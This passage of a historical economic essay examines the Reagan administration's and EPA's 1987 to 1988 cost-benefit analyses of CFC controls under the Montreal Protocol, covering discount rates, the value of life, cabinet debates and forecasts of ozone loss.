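Claussen's figures were low because she assumed that firms would take the cheapest steps available, though she warned that not all of them would. Moore started from EPA's higher figure and arrived at $13 billion, presumably by extending the costs past 2000. He added that the true cost could be much lower if substitutes turned out cheaper than expected. If he had used a lower cost, his ratio of benefits to costs would have been well above 100.

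The price of substitutes was the main unknown. Du Pont, a leading producer, told an EPA panel that it could sell a replacement for CFC-12 at $2 to $4 a pound, against about 70 cents for CFC-12. Makers of cars and refrigerators were content with this price because the gas was a small part of their products' cost. Makers of foam insulation were not sure that they could afford the equivalent replacement for CFC-11. The panel of chemists, engineers and toxicologists concluded that the new chemicals were slow to appear because nobody would yet pay more for them, and that with worldwide regulation they could be on sale within six years.

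That conclusion bore directly on the further 30 percent cut. EPA and others thought that firms could meet a freeze by cheaply conserving CFCs and would not need substitutes for some time, so only a cut of 50 percent or more would raise CFC prices enough to bring substitutes to market. Some opponents of scheduled cuts argued that a freeze would provide enough incentive. Moore's calculation did not settle this, because he put a value on the deaths that each step would prevent but not on the new chemicals that a firm schedule might lead companies to develop.

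### How much the ratio could withstand

If each death prevented is valued at $1.34 million, the freeze and the 20 percent cut would have covered their costs by preventing about 9,700 American deaths, 1 percent of Moore's figure. An official who saw only a 1-in-50 chance that EPA's forecast was right, and expected no harm otherwise, would still have found the expected benefits about twice the costs. Doubts about the models were therefore a poor reason to reject these two measures, unless one was almost certain that there would be no harm.

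The treatment of time was a greater weakness. Moore did not state his discount rate or his value for a life, but the result limits the possibilities. Many of the people whose deaths he counted had not been born, so suppose that a typical death lay 75 years ahead. To be worth $1.34 million in 1987, preventing that death would have to be worth the following amount when it happened:

| Yearly discount rate | Value in 75 years |
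|---|---|
| 1 percent | $2.8 million |
| 2 percent | $5.9 million |
| 6 percent | $106 million |

EPA valued a life at $3 million in 1988. Moore must therefore have used either a very low discount rate or a higher one combined with a value of life that rose over time, which has much the same effect.

Stephen DeCanio, a senior economist on the CEA's staff during the dispute, gives the reasoning in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003). He writes that people in the administration recognized before the Montreal Protocol that the analysis could not avoid ethics, because it had to value risks to life and weigh one generation against another. They adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, which broadly means that a death counts equally whenever the person is born. He argues that once they had done so, any reasonable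 comparison overwhelmingly favored regulation.

DeCanio was describing work close to his own 16 years later, but the arithmetic supports his account. With a constant $3 million value of life and a 6 percent discount rate, each death 75 years away would be worth about $38,000. The freeze and the 20 percent cut would still pass, with benefits of about $38 billion, roughly three times their costs. The further 30 percent cut would be worth only about $3 billion, and EPA thought that a cut of that size from current use might cost $3 billion to $4 billion by 2000 alone. The case for this further cut, which the agencies were fighting over, therefore probably depended on neutrality between generations, although the case for the first steps did not.

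Moore wrote that the further cut appeared justified on current knowledge, though with a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs, which he did not calculate. He added that governments would not make the cut until they had completed another scientific, technical and economic review. On his figures, the cut would have failed the cost-benefit test only if it cost more than $106 billion, over eight times his upper limit for the cost of the first steps.

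### What the cabinet received

Moore got a paragraph into the fact sheet that OMB prepared for the cabinet for the 20 May meeting, but OMB changed it. OMB kept the two death figures and the cost estimates from industry and EPA, but replaced Moore's dollar figures with "on the order of hundreds of billions". It left out the $13 billion, the ratio and his judgment that the further 30 percent cut appeared justified. It also presented the paragraph as the CEA's view. Moore's draft and the fact sheet are both in the file of the CEA's chairman, Beryl Sprinkel, now at the Reagan Library as *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*.

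OMB was among the doubters and may have softened the paragraph deliberately, but there is little evidence that it did. The CEA's own talking points also valued the deaths in "hundreds of billions", and a cabinet member could easily see that this far exceeded a few billion in costs. Omitting the judgment on the further cut mattered more, because the agencies already broadly agreed on a freeze and most accepted a 20 percent cut.

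Sprinkel had the ratio to hand if he wanted it. His talking points began from the aim of a policy whose benefits outweighed its costs, and they gave the CEA's estimate of about 100 to 1 for the first steps. They listed several reasons for doubt:

- People might change their behavior to avoid the sun.
- Doctors might find better ways to detect and treat cancer, though nobody could predict what these would cost.
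- Other greenhouse gases were slowing the loss of ozone, so controls on those gases would make the problem worse.
- The growth of CFC use was hard to forecast, especially in developing countries.

Even so, the advice was to keep negotiating along the lines of the chairman's text, provided the United States protected its interests on voting, trade, the coverage of chemicals and countries, and exemptions for developing countries. Alan Hill, who headed the White House Council on Environmental Quality, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He wrote on the day of the meeting that it was quite late to reverse a position that American agencies had worked out in intensive discussions and that fitted the chairman's compromise.

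### Hats, sunglasses and sunscreen

The meeting of 20 May failed to resolve the dispute, and nine days later it drew public ridicule. Hodel had reportedly suggested to the Council that the government could urge people to wear hats, sunglasses and sunscreen instead of restricting CFCs. Environmentalists called this the "Ray-Ban Plan". In the Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer*, his spokesman said he did not know Hodel's exact words but did not deny the substance. He said that Hodel did not particularly favor a public awareness campaign and only wanted the president to have several options. Time's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* treated this explanation as a retreat.

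The idea that people could protect themselves by changing their habits had some basis as a criticism of the estimates, because Moore had assumed that they would not change their behavior. OMB had told the cabinet that people's habits had tended to increase skin cancer, and so a change in habits could reduce it. If Americans covered up as the ozone thinned, controls would prevent fewer deaths.

But precautions also have costs, and the CEA had made this reply in talking points it prepared for Sprinkel before the newspapers had the story. Economists measure such a cost by what people would be willing to pay to avoid it. The CEA wrote that people placed a high value on outdoor recreation and on the freedom to enjoy it "without extensive sun protection". It did not estimate this value, but even a small amount per person could matter compared with the cost of controls. Industry expected a freeze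 to cost about $180 million a year in the mid-1990s, or roughly 70 cents per American. EPA expected a freeze and a 30 percent cut to cost three to four times as much, between $2 and $3 per person. Many people would pay more than that to avoid wearing a hat all summer, although they would not have needed the extra protection until the ozone had thinned.

Another reply came from David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, who said that crops, fish and wildlife would not wear hats and sunglasses. The CEA's ratio did not include the benefits of protecting them, so Hodel's proposal could reduce the benefits that economists had counted but do little to reduce these others.

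### From the Council to the president

In a letter of 1 June to Edwin Meese, the attorney general, who chaired the Council, Shultz defended the State Department's position without mentioning the CEA's ratio. He wrote that a few agencies were trying to reopen the whole negotiation. He warned of lost credibility abroad, a political backlash at home and, worst of all for industry, unilateral American controls imposed by Congress or the courts. He thought that firms could manage the 20 percent cut with existing products and processes, and that the further 30 percent would require substitutes but was 8 to 12 years away, which gave companies enough time to develop them.

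Meese (1987) answered the next day that the Council needed more time. After its first meeting, several members had asked for the scientific facts, the expected effects on health and the environment, and "a study of predicted costs and benefits". The CEA had already done enough of the study to know that it would help the treaty's supporters, though a request of this kind could easily have been a way to delay.

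Three days later the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50 percent and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Bills in both houses would have cut American use by up to 95 percent whatever other countries did. On 9 June Benedick, the chief negotiator, briefed his superiors for the Council's second meeting, where he expected Sprinkel to present a cost-benefit analysis. More than three weeks after Moore's memorandum, he still listed the CEA as possibly one of the agencies that questioned an automatic 30 percent cut, the most disputed part of the treaty.

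By 18 June, when the Council met with Reagan, the CEA supported a strong international treaty. In its talking points for the meeting, it admitted that it had been sceptical at first because environmentalists had too often raised false alarms. It now argued that the health risks of delay were substantial, that the costs of control were relatively small, and that many of the worst effects would fall on later generations. It added that the present generation should neither expose its successors to needless risks nor leave them a weaker economy, which is close to the principle that DeCanio describes. It also argued that other countries would get a free ride if Congress or the courts forced the United States to act alone.

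The Domestic Policy Council was more guarded in its briefing paper for the president, which gave no ratio and no dollar values. The Council told Reagan that a freeze and a 20 percent cut were economically justified, and that further reductions were indicated "in a majority of cases", depending on what scientists and economists learned beforehand. Evidently someone had tried several sets of assumptions, and further reductions were not justified under some of them. The Council did not identify those assumptions, but the discount rate is a likely one. It also told Reagan that some scientists thought projections running as far as 2165 did not properly allow for changes in science, medicine and behavior.

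On the further 30 percent cut, Reagan had three choices:

- Only EPA and the State Department wanted it to be automatic.
- Six agencies, including the Justice, Defense and Energy departments, wanted it to depend on a favorable vote.
- Interior, Commerce and OSTP wanted no further cut in the schedule at all.

The paper did not name the CEA as a supporter of any of these options.

### Reagan's decision

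In his diary for 18 June, Reagan wrote of the decision, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialed the options that the State Department and EPA preferred, including both automatic cuts, on a copy of the Council's paper. On 25 June Nancy Risque, the cabinet secretary, sent him the White House's *Stratospheric Ozone Decision Memorandum* (1987) so that he could send his decisions to the negotiators before their 29 June session. The documents don't show why he chose these options, and historians and economists still disagree about how much the CEA's analysis mattered to him.

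The analysis could in any case have supported only part of what he approved.

| Issue | Reagan's choice | Bearing of the CEA's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at 1986 levels | Yes | Strong support, together with the 20 percent cut |
| 20 percent cut | Yes, automatic unless two-thirds vote against it | Strong support for the cut, none for the voting rule |
| Further 30 percent cut | Yes, automatic unless two-thirds vote against it | Weaker support, and only after a review |
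| Eventual removal of the threat to ozone | Yes, guided by scientific reviews | Not addressed |
| Participation | Treaty to take effect once a substantial proportion of producing and consuming countries had ratified it | Not addressed |
| Developing countries | Some growth in their own use allowed until 2000 | Not addressed |
| Voting | Extra weight for large producers and consumers | Not addressed |
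| Trade | Restrictions on imports from countries outside the treaty | Not addressed |
| Credit for the 1978 aerosol ban | No | Not addressed |

The CEA had valued the first two steps, the freeze and the 20 percent cut, only as a package, so its $1,328 billion and its ratio of about 100 apply to the two combined. Claussen's figures and the arithmetic of growth both suggest that the freeze accounted for most of the benefit. The administration evidently thought so too. Under the decision memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published, the delegation was to seek the freeze to achieve "a majority of the health and environmental benefits" and to encourage substitutes. The benefit-cost ratio of the 20 percent cut alone was therefore probably far below 100, though nobody seems to have calculated it.

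The agencies disagreed most sharply over whether the cuts should be automatic or require a vote, which was a question of who should bear the risk of deadlock. Thomas and Shultz thought that companies would invest in substitutes only if they could count on the cuts happening. The agencies that preferred a vote wanted members to see the evidence before committing themselves. Moore's estimate was consistent with either view because he had assumed that the cut would happen after a review.

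The benefits depended most on the terms for other countries, which the CEA had not analysed. The 992,900 deaths in its estimate would be prevented only if most of the world kept to the limits. The paper for the 20 May meeting warned that the concessions in the chairman's text could double the ceiling on global production if developing countries used them in full. Even then, production in 2050 on EPA's central growth path would have been well under half its level without controls, so the benefits of the first steps would probably still have far exceeded their costs. But the concessions would have added several times as much production as the 20 percent cut removed. Reagan nevertheless approved the grace period, which every agency on the Council supported because the treaty could not work for long if developing countries stayed out. He had the decision memorandum add that he expected ratification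 by "well above a majority" of the major producing and consuming countries before the treaty took effect.

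## December 1987 to August 1988: EPA's full account of benefits and costs

EPA published its draft regulatory impact analysis in December 1987, three months after governments concluded the Montreal Protocol. It published the final version on 1 August 1988, after the Senate had approved the treaty and Reagan had signed it. The treaty already fixed how far American use of CFCs had to fall, and EPA wrote the analysis to justify the US rule that carried out the treaty.

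The rule would take effect only if the treaty did. That required ratification by at least eleven governments representing two-thirds of world consumption, and by July 1988 only two had ratified. In the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, a spokesman for Senator John Chafee objected that a delay abroad would leave the United States with no controls. Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, thought some other countries might decide they had no need to join the treaty if the United States imposed limits on its own. He predicted the treaty would prevent 3 million American cancer deaths.

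The proposed rule and the draft analysis drew 497 written comments. In response, EPA raised its forecast of CFC growth, reworked its cost estimates and added further tests, including one for progress in medicine. Its main conclusion was still that the benefits far exceeded the costs under nearly every set of assumptions.

EPA had seldom made a full comparison of this kind. *EPA's Use of Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Clark and Miller 1987) reviewed the 15 impact analyses EPA prepared for major rules between 1981 and early 1986, and found that only six put a dollar value on net benefits. The largest net benefit was $6.7 billion, from a stricter limit on lead in motor fuel. EPA's net benefit for the CFC rule was about 500 times as large. Much of the difference comes from the time span, because EPA counted harm to people born as late as 2074, who would mostly die in the twenty-second century.

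### The world without controls

EPA divided the world into six regions and projected the use of each gas in each region. In the draft it had assumed that American use would grow by 2.5 percent a year. But American production of CFC-11 rose by 11 percent between 1986 and 1987, and production of CFC-12 by 14 percent. EPA therefore raised the American growth rate to 3.75 percent until 1992 and kept 2.5 percent after that. It assumed 15 percent a year for China and India until 1992 and 10 percent from then until 2000. For the Soviet Union it used the 8 percent that the Soviet government had announced for the years to 1990. It assumed that CFC use would grow by 2.5 percent a year everywhere from 2000 to 2050 and then stop growing.

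In this no-controls baseline, world use rises from about 1 billion kilograms in 1986 to more than 7 billion in 2050, with each gas weighted by its power to destroy ozone. That is an average growth rate of about 3 percent a year. Ozone loss is slow at first and then very fast:

| Year | Ozone loss without controls |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0 percent |
| 2025 | 4.6 percent |
| 2050 | 15.7 percent |
| 2075 | 50 percent (capped) |

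The loss continues after 2050, although use has levelled off, because the gases keep accumulating. EPA's model produced losses above 50 percent, but EPA capped them at that level because it used a simplified statistical version of the Livermore model, and the data behind that version did not cover larger losses.

EPA pointed out that the cap makes its damage estimate too low in the long run, which is correct if the model was right up to that point. But the forecast loss more than triples in the 25 years before the model reaches the cap, and most of the deaths EPA counted come from the years after 2050. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the part of the forecast that was hardest to check. A United Nations workshop in April 1987 had compared the simplified model with more complex ones and found its results within their range, though slightly low in some cases.

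The 1988 baseline of 179 million extra skin cancers was also close to the worst of the six scenarios in EPA's own risk assessment, which had a little over 200 million. In May 1987 EPA's Eileen Claussen had expected about 2 million deaths if CFC use grew by 2.5 percent a year. By August 1988 the figure was 3.7 million. The faster growth before 2000 probably explains part of the increase.

Other evidence suggested that the forecast might underestimate ozone loss. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that global ozone had already fallen by more than expected and linked CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole. EPA judged it premature to change its model and left these findings out of the final analysis.

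### Participation by other countries

To forecast the treaty's effects, EPA had to estimate how widely countries would comply with it. It assumed full compliance by the United States, 94 percent participation among other developed countries, measured by their 1986 production, and 65 percent participation among developing countries. Before Montreal, it had assumed 80 percent for developed countries outside the Soviet bloc, and it raised the figure after the Soviet Union signed.

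EPA also assumed that the treaty would slow the growth of CFC use in countries that stayed outside it. Once companies expected regulation, they would stop investing in new products that needed CFCs. Countries outside the treaty would then buy the newer technology, or adopt it so that they could keep exporting to members. EPA called this "technological rechanneling". In the case closest to the treaty, EPA assumed that CFC use in developing countries that refused to join would grow at half its baseline rate. Over the first half of the twenty-first century, such a country's use would less than double instead of more than tripling.

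This was a favorable assumption, since a country outside the treaty might instead have bought cheap CFC equipment that members no longer wanted. EPA admitted it had based these rates on qualitative judgment and that other hypotheses were plausible.

The table gives results for five worldwide options. EPA also analyzed two others in which the United States would do more than other countries. The deaths are those among Americans born before 2075, beyond the number expected with an undamaged ozone layer.

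| Option | Ozone loss by 2075 | Extra American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 50 percent (capped) | 3,740,000 |
| CFC freeze | 6.9 percent | 316,000 |
| Freeze, then 20 percent cut | 5.6 percent | 249,000 |
| Freeze, then cuts to 50 percent | 4.0 percent | 173,000 |
| Freeze, then cuts to 80 percent | 2.7 percent | 119,000 |
| Cuts to 50 percent and a halon freeze | 1.9 percent | 91,000 |

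EPA designed the last option to resemble the Montreal Protocol. Thomas had once called for a 95 percent cut, but the Los Angeles Times reported that new research had convinced him a 50 percent cut would keep ozone at its current level. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council thought the rules too weak and too slow.

The two men's disagreement depended partly on gases that the treaty did not cover. EPA had estimated that the world would need to cut emissions by about 85 percent to stop CFC-11 and CFC-12 from accumulating. A 50 percent cut looked sufficient in the model because the model assumed that methane and carbon dioxide, which offset ozone loss, would keep increasing. When EPA ran the same option with global warming held to 2°C, the ozone loss was much larger. Thomas's claim therefore held only if governments did little to limit climate change.

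### From 179 million cancers to 3.7 million deaths

EPA applied its dose-response formula and its death rates for nonmelanoma cancers to the new baseline. It estimated melanoma deaths directly, using a study of how American death rates vary with ultraviolet exposure.

| Cancer | Extra cases | Share assumed fatal | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squamous-cell | 86.5 million | 3.75 percent | 3,245,000 |
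| Basal-cell | 91.5 million | 0.31 percent | 284,000 |
| Melanoma | 0.9 million | estimated separately | 211,000 |
| Total | 178.9 million | | 3,740,000 |

Squamous-cell cancer accounts for less than half of the cases but 87 percent of the deaths, so the result depends mainly on its 3.75 percent death rate. The evidence for that rate was weak, because EPA had to divide a rough overall death rate of 1 percent between the two types of cancer.

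Dividing the deaths differently between squamous-cell and basal-cell cancers would have changed the forecast, even if the overall fatality rate of 1 percent was right. Without any ozone loss, EPA expected 37 million squamous-cell and 123 million basal-cell cancers in the same population, with 1.77 million deaths. If only 2 percent of the squamous-cell cases were fatal, about 0.84 percent of the basal-cell cases would have to be fatal to keep the total at 1.77 million. At those rates, ozone loss would cause about 2.5 million extra nonmelanoma deaths instead of 3.5 million, because it adds proportionately more squamous-cell cancers. An error of this size would hardly affect a comparison in which benefits exceed costs more than a hundredfold, though it would matter for planning cancer treatment.

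### The value of preventing a death

EPA assumed that its $3 million value of a life would rise with national income per person, by an average of 1.7 percent a year until 2075, since richer people will pay more to reduce a risk. It then discounted the result at 2 percent a year. The two rates nearly cancel, so a life saved in 2075 has almost the same present value as one saved in 2025. The table shows how much these choices matter.

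| Assumptions | Death prevented in 2025 | Death prevented in 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising value, 2 percent discount rate (EPA's main case) | $2.7 million | $2.3 million |
| Fixed $3 million, 2 percent | $1.4 million | $500,000 |
| Rising value, 6 percent | $570,000 | $72,000 |
| Fixed $3 million, 6 percent | $290,000 | $16,000 |

EPA therefore valued preventing a death in 2075 at more than four times what the $3 million figure and 2 percent discount rate would imply by themselves. Economists can defend the rising value, because anyone who justifies discounting by expecting future people to be richer should also expect them to pay more for safety. But it makes EPA's method much more favorable to long-term protection than the 2 percent rate alone suggests.

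EPA's totals come to about $940,000 for each death prevented. This is lower than every 2 percent figure in the table except the one for a fixed value of life in 2075. Most of the deaths would occur after 2075, when the value of a life apparently stops rising in the calculation but discounting continues.

In May 1987 the White House economist Thomas Moore had valued each death prevented at about $1.34 million. EPA used a lower value but counted many more deaths prevented. For a freeze and a 20 percent cut, Moore counted 992,900 deaths prevented, worth $1,328 billion, while EPA counted about 3.5 million, worth $3,272 billion. EPA's cost estimate of $12 billion was just below Moore's upper limit of $13 billion. The ratio of benefits to costs for these two steps rose from about 100 to about 280, almost entirely because EPA now expected more people to die without controls.

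### The remaining benefits

For the option closest to the treaty, preventing deaths accounts for $3,440 billion of the $3,575 billion in benefits, or 96 percent. The rest comes from preventing nonfatal skin cancers, cataracts and a few kinds of environmental damage.

Nobody had published figures on what a case of skin cancer costs, so in July 1987 EPA gathered a group of specialists to ask about treatment, follow-up visits and lost work. From their answers it derived average costs of $4,000 for a basal-cell cancer, $7,000 for a squamous-cell cancer and $15,000 for a melanoma. It left out pain, suffering and unpaid care. EPA valued the avoided nonfatal harm from skin cancer at about $74 billion.

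Cataracts added only $3 billion, which looks like a mistake. The treaty option would prevent nearly 19 million cases, and EPA valued each at $15,000. Discounted the same way as the skin cancers, they should together be worth roughly ten times as much. Correcting the figure would raise total benefits by less than 1 percent.

The environmental estimates, about $58 billion in all, rest on very few experiments:

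- **Fish:** EPA took one study of anchovy larvae and applied it to the whole American commercial catch, including tuna, lobster and clams.
- **Crops:** From field trials on soybeans, it estimated that yields fall by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of ozone lost, and it assumed the same for wheat, corn, rice and other grains. It stopped at a 7.5 percent fall because the trials had not simulated ozone losses above 25 percent.
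- **Smog:** More ultraviolet light produces more ozone at ground level, where it damages crops. EPA estimated the increase from studies of Nashville, Philadelphia and Los Angeles.
- **Plastics:** It counted the cost of adding more chemical stabilizer to plastics used outdoors.
- **Sea level:** It counted the damage to major ports, since CFCs also warm the climate.

EPA warned that the true environmental effects could be much larger or smaller than these figures. It put no value on damage to the immune system, the effect of smog on people's lungs, or harm to forests, wetlands and marine ecosystems, whose economic consequences it thought could be "perhaps catastrophic". It also put no value on most effects of a warmer climate, although its model implied that gases released by 2075 would eventually cause 6.0°C of warming without controls and 4.4°C with the treaty. It counted only benefits to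 the United States.

Almost all of these omissions make the estimated benefits too low. They could not change the conclusion about the treaty, but they could affect the conclusions about each further cut, where the gap between measured benefits and costs is much narrower.

### How EPA estimated the costs

EPA based its cost estimates on the work of engineering contractors, who studied 74 uses of CFCs and halons, from hospital sterilizers to car air conditioners, and listed ways to reduce each one. A firm might switch to another chemical, recover and reuse the gas, or give up the product. For each method, the contractors estimated the cost of materials, labor, energy, equipment, retooling and training, and how much of the industry could adopt it in each of three periods. EPA then picked the combination of methods that achieved the required cut at the lowest total cost.

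The method has one obvious gap, which is that engineers could not estimate the cost of replacing a gas in unknown uses. A RAND study had failed to trace 31 percent of the CFC-12 that Americans used in 1985.

The largest uncertainty was how quickly firms would act, so EPA used two main sets of assumptions. Case 1 assumed that industries would adopt the new methods late and that the methods would work less well than hoped, while Case 2 assumed prompt adoption and more success. Up to 2075, a CFC freeze would cost $7 billion in Case 2 and $19 billion in Case 1, and the strictest option would cost $24 billion and $65 billion. Case 1 was about 2.7 times as expensive as Case 2 for both options, which suggests a cost of up to $57 billion for the option closest to the treaty.

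The cost in the early years depended mostly on how quickly a few industries cut their CFC use. If nearly every industry was slow, the cost up to 2000 would be $2.9 billion. It would fall to $1.1 billion if just five groups moved fast: the garages that serviced car air conditioners, the makers of those air conditioners, hospitals, aerosol producers and firms that used CFC solvents.

EPA counted as costs only the extra resources the economy would use, as RAND had done in 1981. Suppose users want 100 kilograms of a CFC and the quota allows 80. They must find ways to save 20 kilograms, the most expensive of which costs $2 per kilogram, so the economy loses at most $40 in resources. The CFC's price also rises by $2 per kilogram, and buyers pay $160 more for the 80 kilograms. EPA did not count this $160 because it is a transfer to whoever holds the quota.

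EPA estimated that these transfers would total between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion up to 2000. They would go to the chemical companies, because EPA planned to give free quotas to the firms that had made or imported the gases in 1986. EPA preferred this to an auction, which it thought would create too much uncertainty in the first years, and to a fee alone, which would not guarantee the required cut.

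Free quotas gave producers less reason to bring substitutes to market, because producers earned more when CFCs were scarce. EPA calculated that if users adapted slowly, a one-year delay in substitutes would increase the transfers by $2.7 billion. A two-year delay would increase them by over $10 billion and make the 20 percent cut of 1993 hard to achieve. If users adapted quickly, a delay would have little effect, because conserving CFCs was usually cheaper than buying substitutes. EPA noted that a fee on top of the quotas would remove the incentive to delay.

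The estimates leave out the cost of administering the rule, temporary layoffs while firms installed new equipment, and any unknown hazards of the replacement chemicals. Kevin Fay of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group that praised the rule for following the treaty, told the Los Angeles Times that the rule would double the price of CFCs and cost industry $5.5 billion by 2010, a figure of the same order of magnitude as EPA's. Even if the true cost had been a hundred times Fay's figure, the benefits in EPA's analysis would have been more than six times the cost.

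### What each step added

EPA compared the benefits to people born before 2075 with the costs incurred up to 2075. All figures are present values in billions of 1985 dollars, calculated using a 2 percent discount rate and the lower cost estimates (Case 2).

| Option | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC freeze | 3,314 | 7 | 3,307 |
| 20 percent cut | 3,396 | 12 | 3,384 |
| 50 percent cut | 3,488 | 13 | 3,475 |
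| 80 percent cut | 3,553 | 22 | 3,531 |
| 50 percent cut and halon freeze | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

The freeze has by far the highest ratio of benefits to costs, at more than 470 to 1, while the option closest to the treaty has the largest net benefit. The table below gives the change from each option to the next.

| Step | Extra benefit | Extra cost | Extra benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
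| No controls to freeze | 3,314 | 7 | 473 |
| Freeze to 20 percent cut | 82 | 5 | 16 |
| 20 to 50 percent cut | 92 | 1 | 92 |
| 50 to 80 percent cut | 65 | 9 | 7 |
| Adding a halon freeze to the 50 percent cut | 87 | 8 | 11 |

The freeze accounts for 93 percent of the benefit of the treaty option. As in Claussen's figures, this is because use would otherwise keep growing, so the benefit of the freeze depends heavily on the growth forecast. If CFC use had been going to stay flat for a century, a freeze would have had no costs or benefits. The estimates for the later steps depend less on that forecast, because each step is compared with a case in which participating countries have already capped their use. Together, the two further cuts and the halon freeze in the treaty option add $261 billion in benefits for $14 billion in costs.

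In the table, going from a 20 to a 50 percent cut appears to cost only $1 billion, although it means giving up another 30 percent of 1986 use. The likely reason is technological rechanneling, which EPA applied to the United States as well. It assumed that American demand would grow at half the baseline rate if firms expected a 20 percent cut, and at three-eighths of the baseline rate if they expected a 50 percent cut. Demand in 2050 would then be about 2.3 times the 1986 level under the 20 percent cut and 1.9 times under the 50 percent cut, so users would have slightly less CFC to replace by then under the deeper cut. The small difference in cost would therefore come from an assumption about how firms respond to a fixed schedule of cuts, and not from the engineers' estimates. EPA conceded that it could not easily assess what the rechanneling itself would cost, or even whether it would cost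 or save money.

In June 1987, Thomas and Secretary of State Shultz had made much the same argument for automatic cuts. EPA assumed in its analysis that this argument was correct, so the low cost in the table is not independent evidence that they were right.

Of these five options, the one modelled on the treaty had the largest net benefit, which was the test in Executive Order 12291. EPA did not test a worldwide 80 percent cut combined with a halon freeze. Since each measure's benefits exceeded its costs separately, the combination would probably have had an even larger net benefit. The analysis therefore supports the treaty as far better than no controls and better than a freeze alone, but it does not establish that governments had picked the best level of control.

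### Tests of the result

EPA repeated the calculation with different values for its main assumptions. It tried discount rates of zero, 1 and 6 percent, and a value of $12 million per life. Viscusi and Ashford had suggested values above $3 million for risks that people do not choose. EPA varied participation between 75 and 100 percent among developed countries and between 40 and 100 percent among developing ones, and also tested a case in which only the existing signatories took part. It tried slower growth in CFC use before 1992, faster and slower growth in other gases, and medical progress that would make skin cancer rarer.

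The discount rate affected the result most. The value of the cancer deaths prevented by the treaty option fell from about 160 times the cost at a 2 percent rate to about 12 times at 6 percent.

A ratio of 12 is still high, but it applies to the whole package, which the freeze dominates. At a 2 percent discount rate, the prevented deaths from the steps beyond the freeze were worth about 17 times their cost. If their value fell in the same proportion as the package's, the ratio for those steps at 6 percent would be about 1.3. The halon freeze on its own would fail the cost-benefit test, with a ratio of about 0.75. These figures are rough because the benefits and costs of each step fall at different times. They match the pattern in Moore's numbers a year earlier, in which the first steps passed at any reasonable discount rate and the further cuts passed only at a low one.

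The value assigned to a life mattered much less. Even if preventing deaths had been the only benefit, at a 2 percent discount rate the treaty option would have covered its costs with a life valued at under $20,000, or at about $50,000 if industry adapted slowly. The forecast of deaths had a similar margin for error. On the same basis and at EPA's average value for a life, the treaty option needed to prevent only about 22,000 deaths to break even, or 0.6 percent of the number EPA expected.

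Medical progress alone could not overturn the result either. If doctors learned to prevent nine out of ten of the deaths at no cost, using the controls to prevent the rest would still be worth about 16 times what the controls cost, at a 2 percent discount rate. With the same medical progress and a 6 percent rate, the ratio would be only about 1.2. Someone who accepted both assumptions could reasonably have doubted that the prevented deaths alone justified the treaty's cost.

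The test of slower CFC growth was weaker than it sounds, because it lowered growth only until 1992. After that it used the baseline rates, so it barely changed the six decades of compound growth that produce most of the damage.

### Beneficiaries who were not yet born

The controls would mostly save different people from those who would pay for them in the 1990s. EPA broke its forecast down by date of birth.

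| Group | Extra deaths without controls | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at the time of the analysis | 66,000 | 2 percent |
| Born 1986 to 2029 | 856,000 | 23 percent |
| Born 2030 to 2074 | 2,818,000 | 75 percent |

Until 2075, EPA gave people not yet born nearly the same weight as the living. It assumed that the value of life would rise by 1.7 percent a year and used a discount rate of 2 percent, so the present value of preventing a death fell by only about 0.3 percent for each year that the death lay in the future. This comes close to the neutrality between generations that Stephen DeCanio, the economist on the White House staff, later described as the administration's principle. A critic could object that a government answers to its living citizens and that EPA had justified a present expense with the deaths of people who did not yet exist. The order's test was the net benefit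 "to society", which does not settle how much weight the unborn should get.

EPA acknowledged that some analysts reject any discounting of human life, and it ran a case with a zero discount rate for them. Its main case was a compromise that discounted money, including what people would pay for safety, but assumed that later generations would be richer and would pay more. The value of life apparently stopped rising after 2075, so deaths after that year counted for progressively less in the main case. A death in 2120 counted for about 40 percent as much as one in 2075.

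The choice of a final year could also distort the comparison, because controls cost money at once while their benefits would continue for centuries. EPA counted costs only through 2075, but counted benefits to people born before then over their whole lives. It reasoned that this could not bias the comparison toward controls, because emissions avoided before 2075 would also protect people born later, whom the main table leaves out. As a check, it extended the calculation to people born between 2075 and 2165 and found that the benefits to them exceeded the costs of those years under every option.

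Another way to answer the objection is to count only the benefits to Americans who were already alive. The treaty option would prevent about 49,000 deaths among them. If these deaths lay 40 years ahead on average, preventing them would be worth about $67 billion, at a fixed $3 million each and a 2 percent discount rate. That is three times EPA's estimate of the cost and slightly more than the cost if industry adapted slowly. The comparison is biased against the controls, because it includes costs that later generations would pay. At a 6 percent discount rate, the benefit falls to about $14 billion. The costs would fall too, because many of them also lie decades ahead, and it would be unclear whether the benefits exceeded them.

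## 1988 to the present: how the forecasts compare with what followed

A forecast in EPA's final analysis of August 1988 was already out of date. In March, the Ozone Trends Panel had re-examined ground-station records and found that, after allowing for natural cycles, ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent from 1969 to 1986. Industry had long argued that governments should wait for a measured loss, and it could no longer make that argument. Later in March, Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

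EPA had forecast a global ozone loss of only 1.0 percent by 2000, even without controls. Lee-Taylor, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Ozone-Depleting Substances on Ultraviolet Radiation and Skin Cancer Rates*, estimate that by the early 1990s ozone-depleting gases had reduced ozone by 3 to 4 percent at 35 degrees latitude, roughly that of Los Angeles. The tropics lost less, so the global average was lower, but EPA's forecast clearly understated the early losses.

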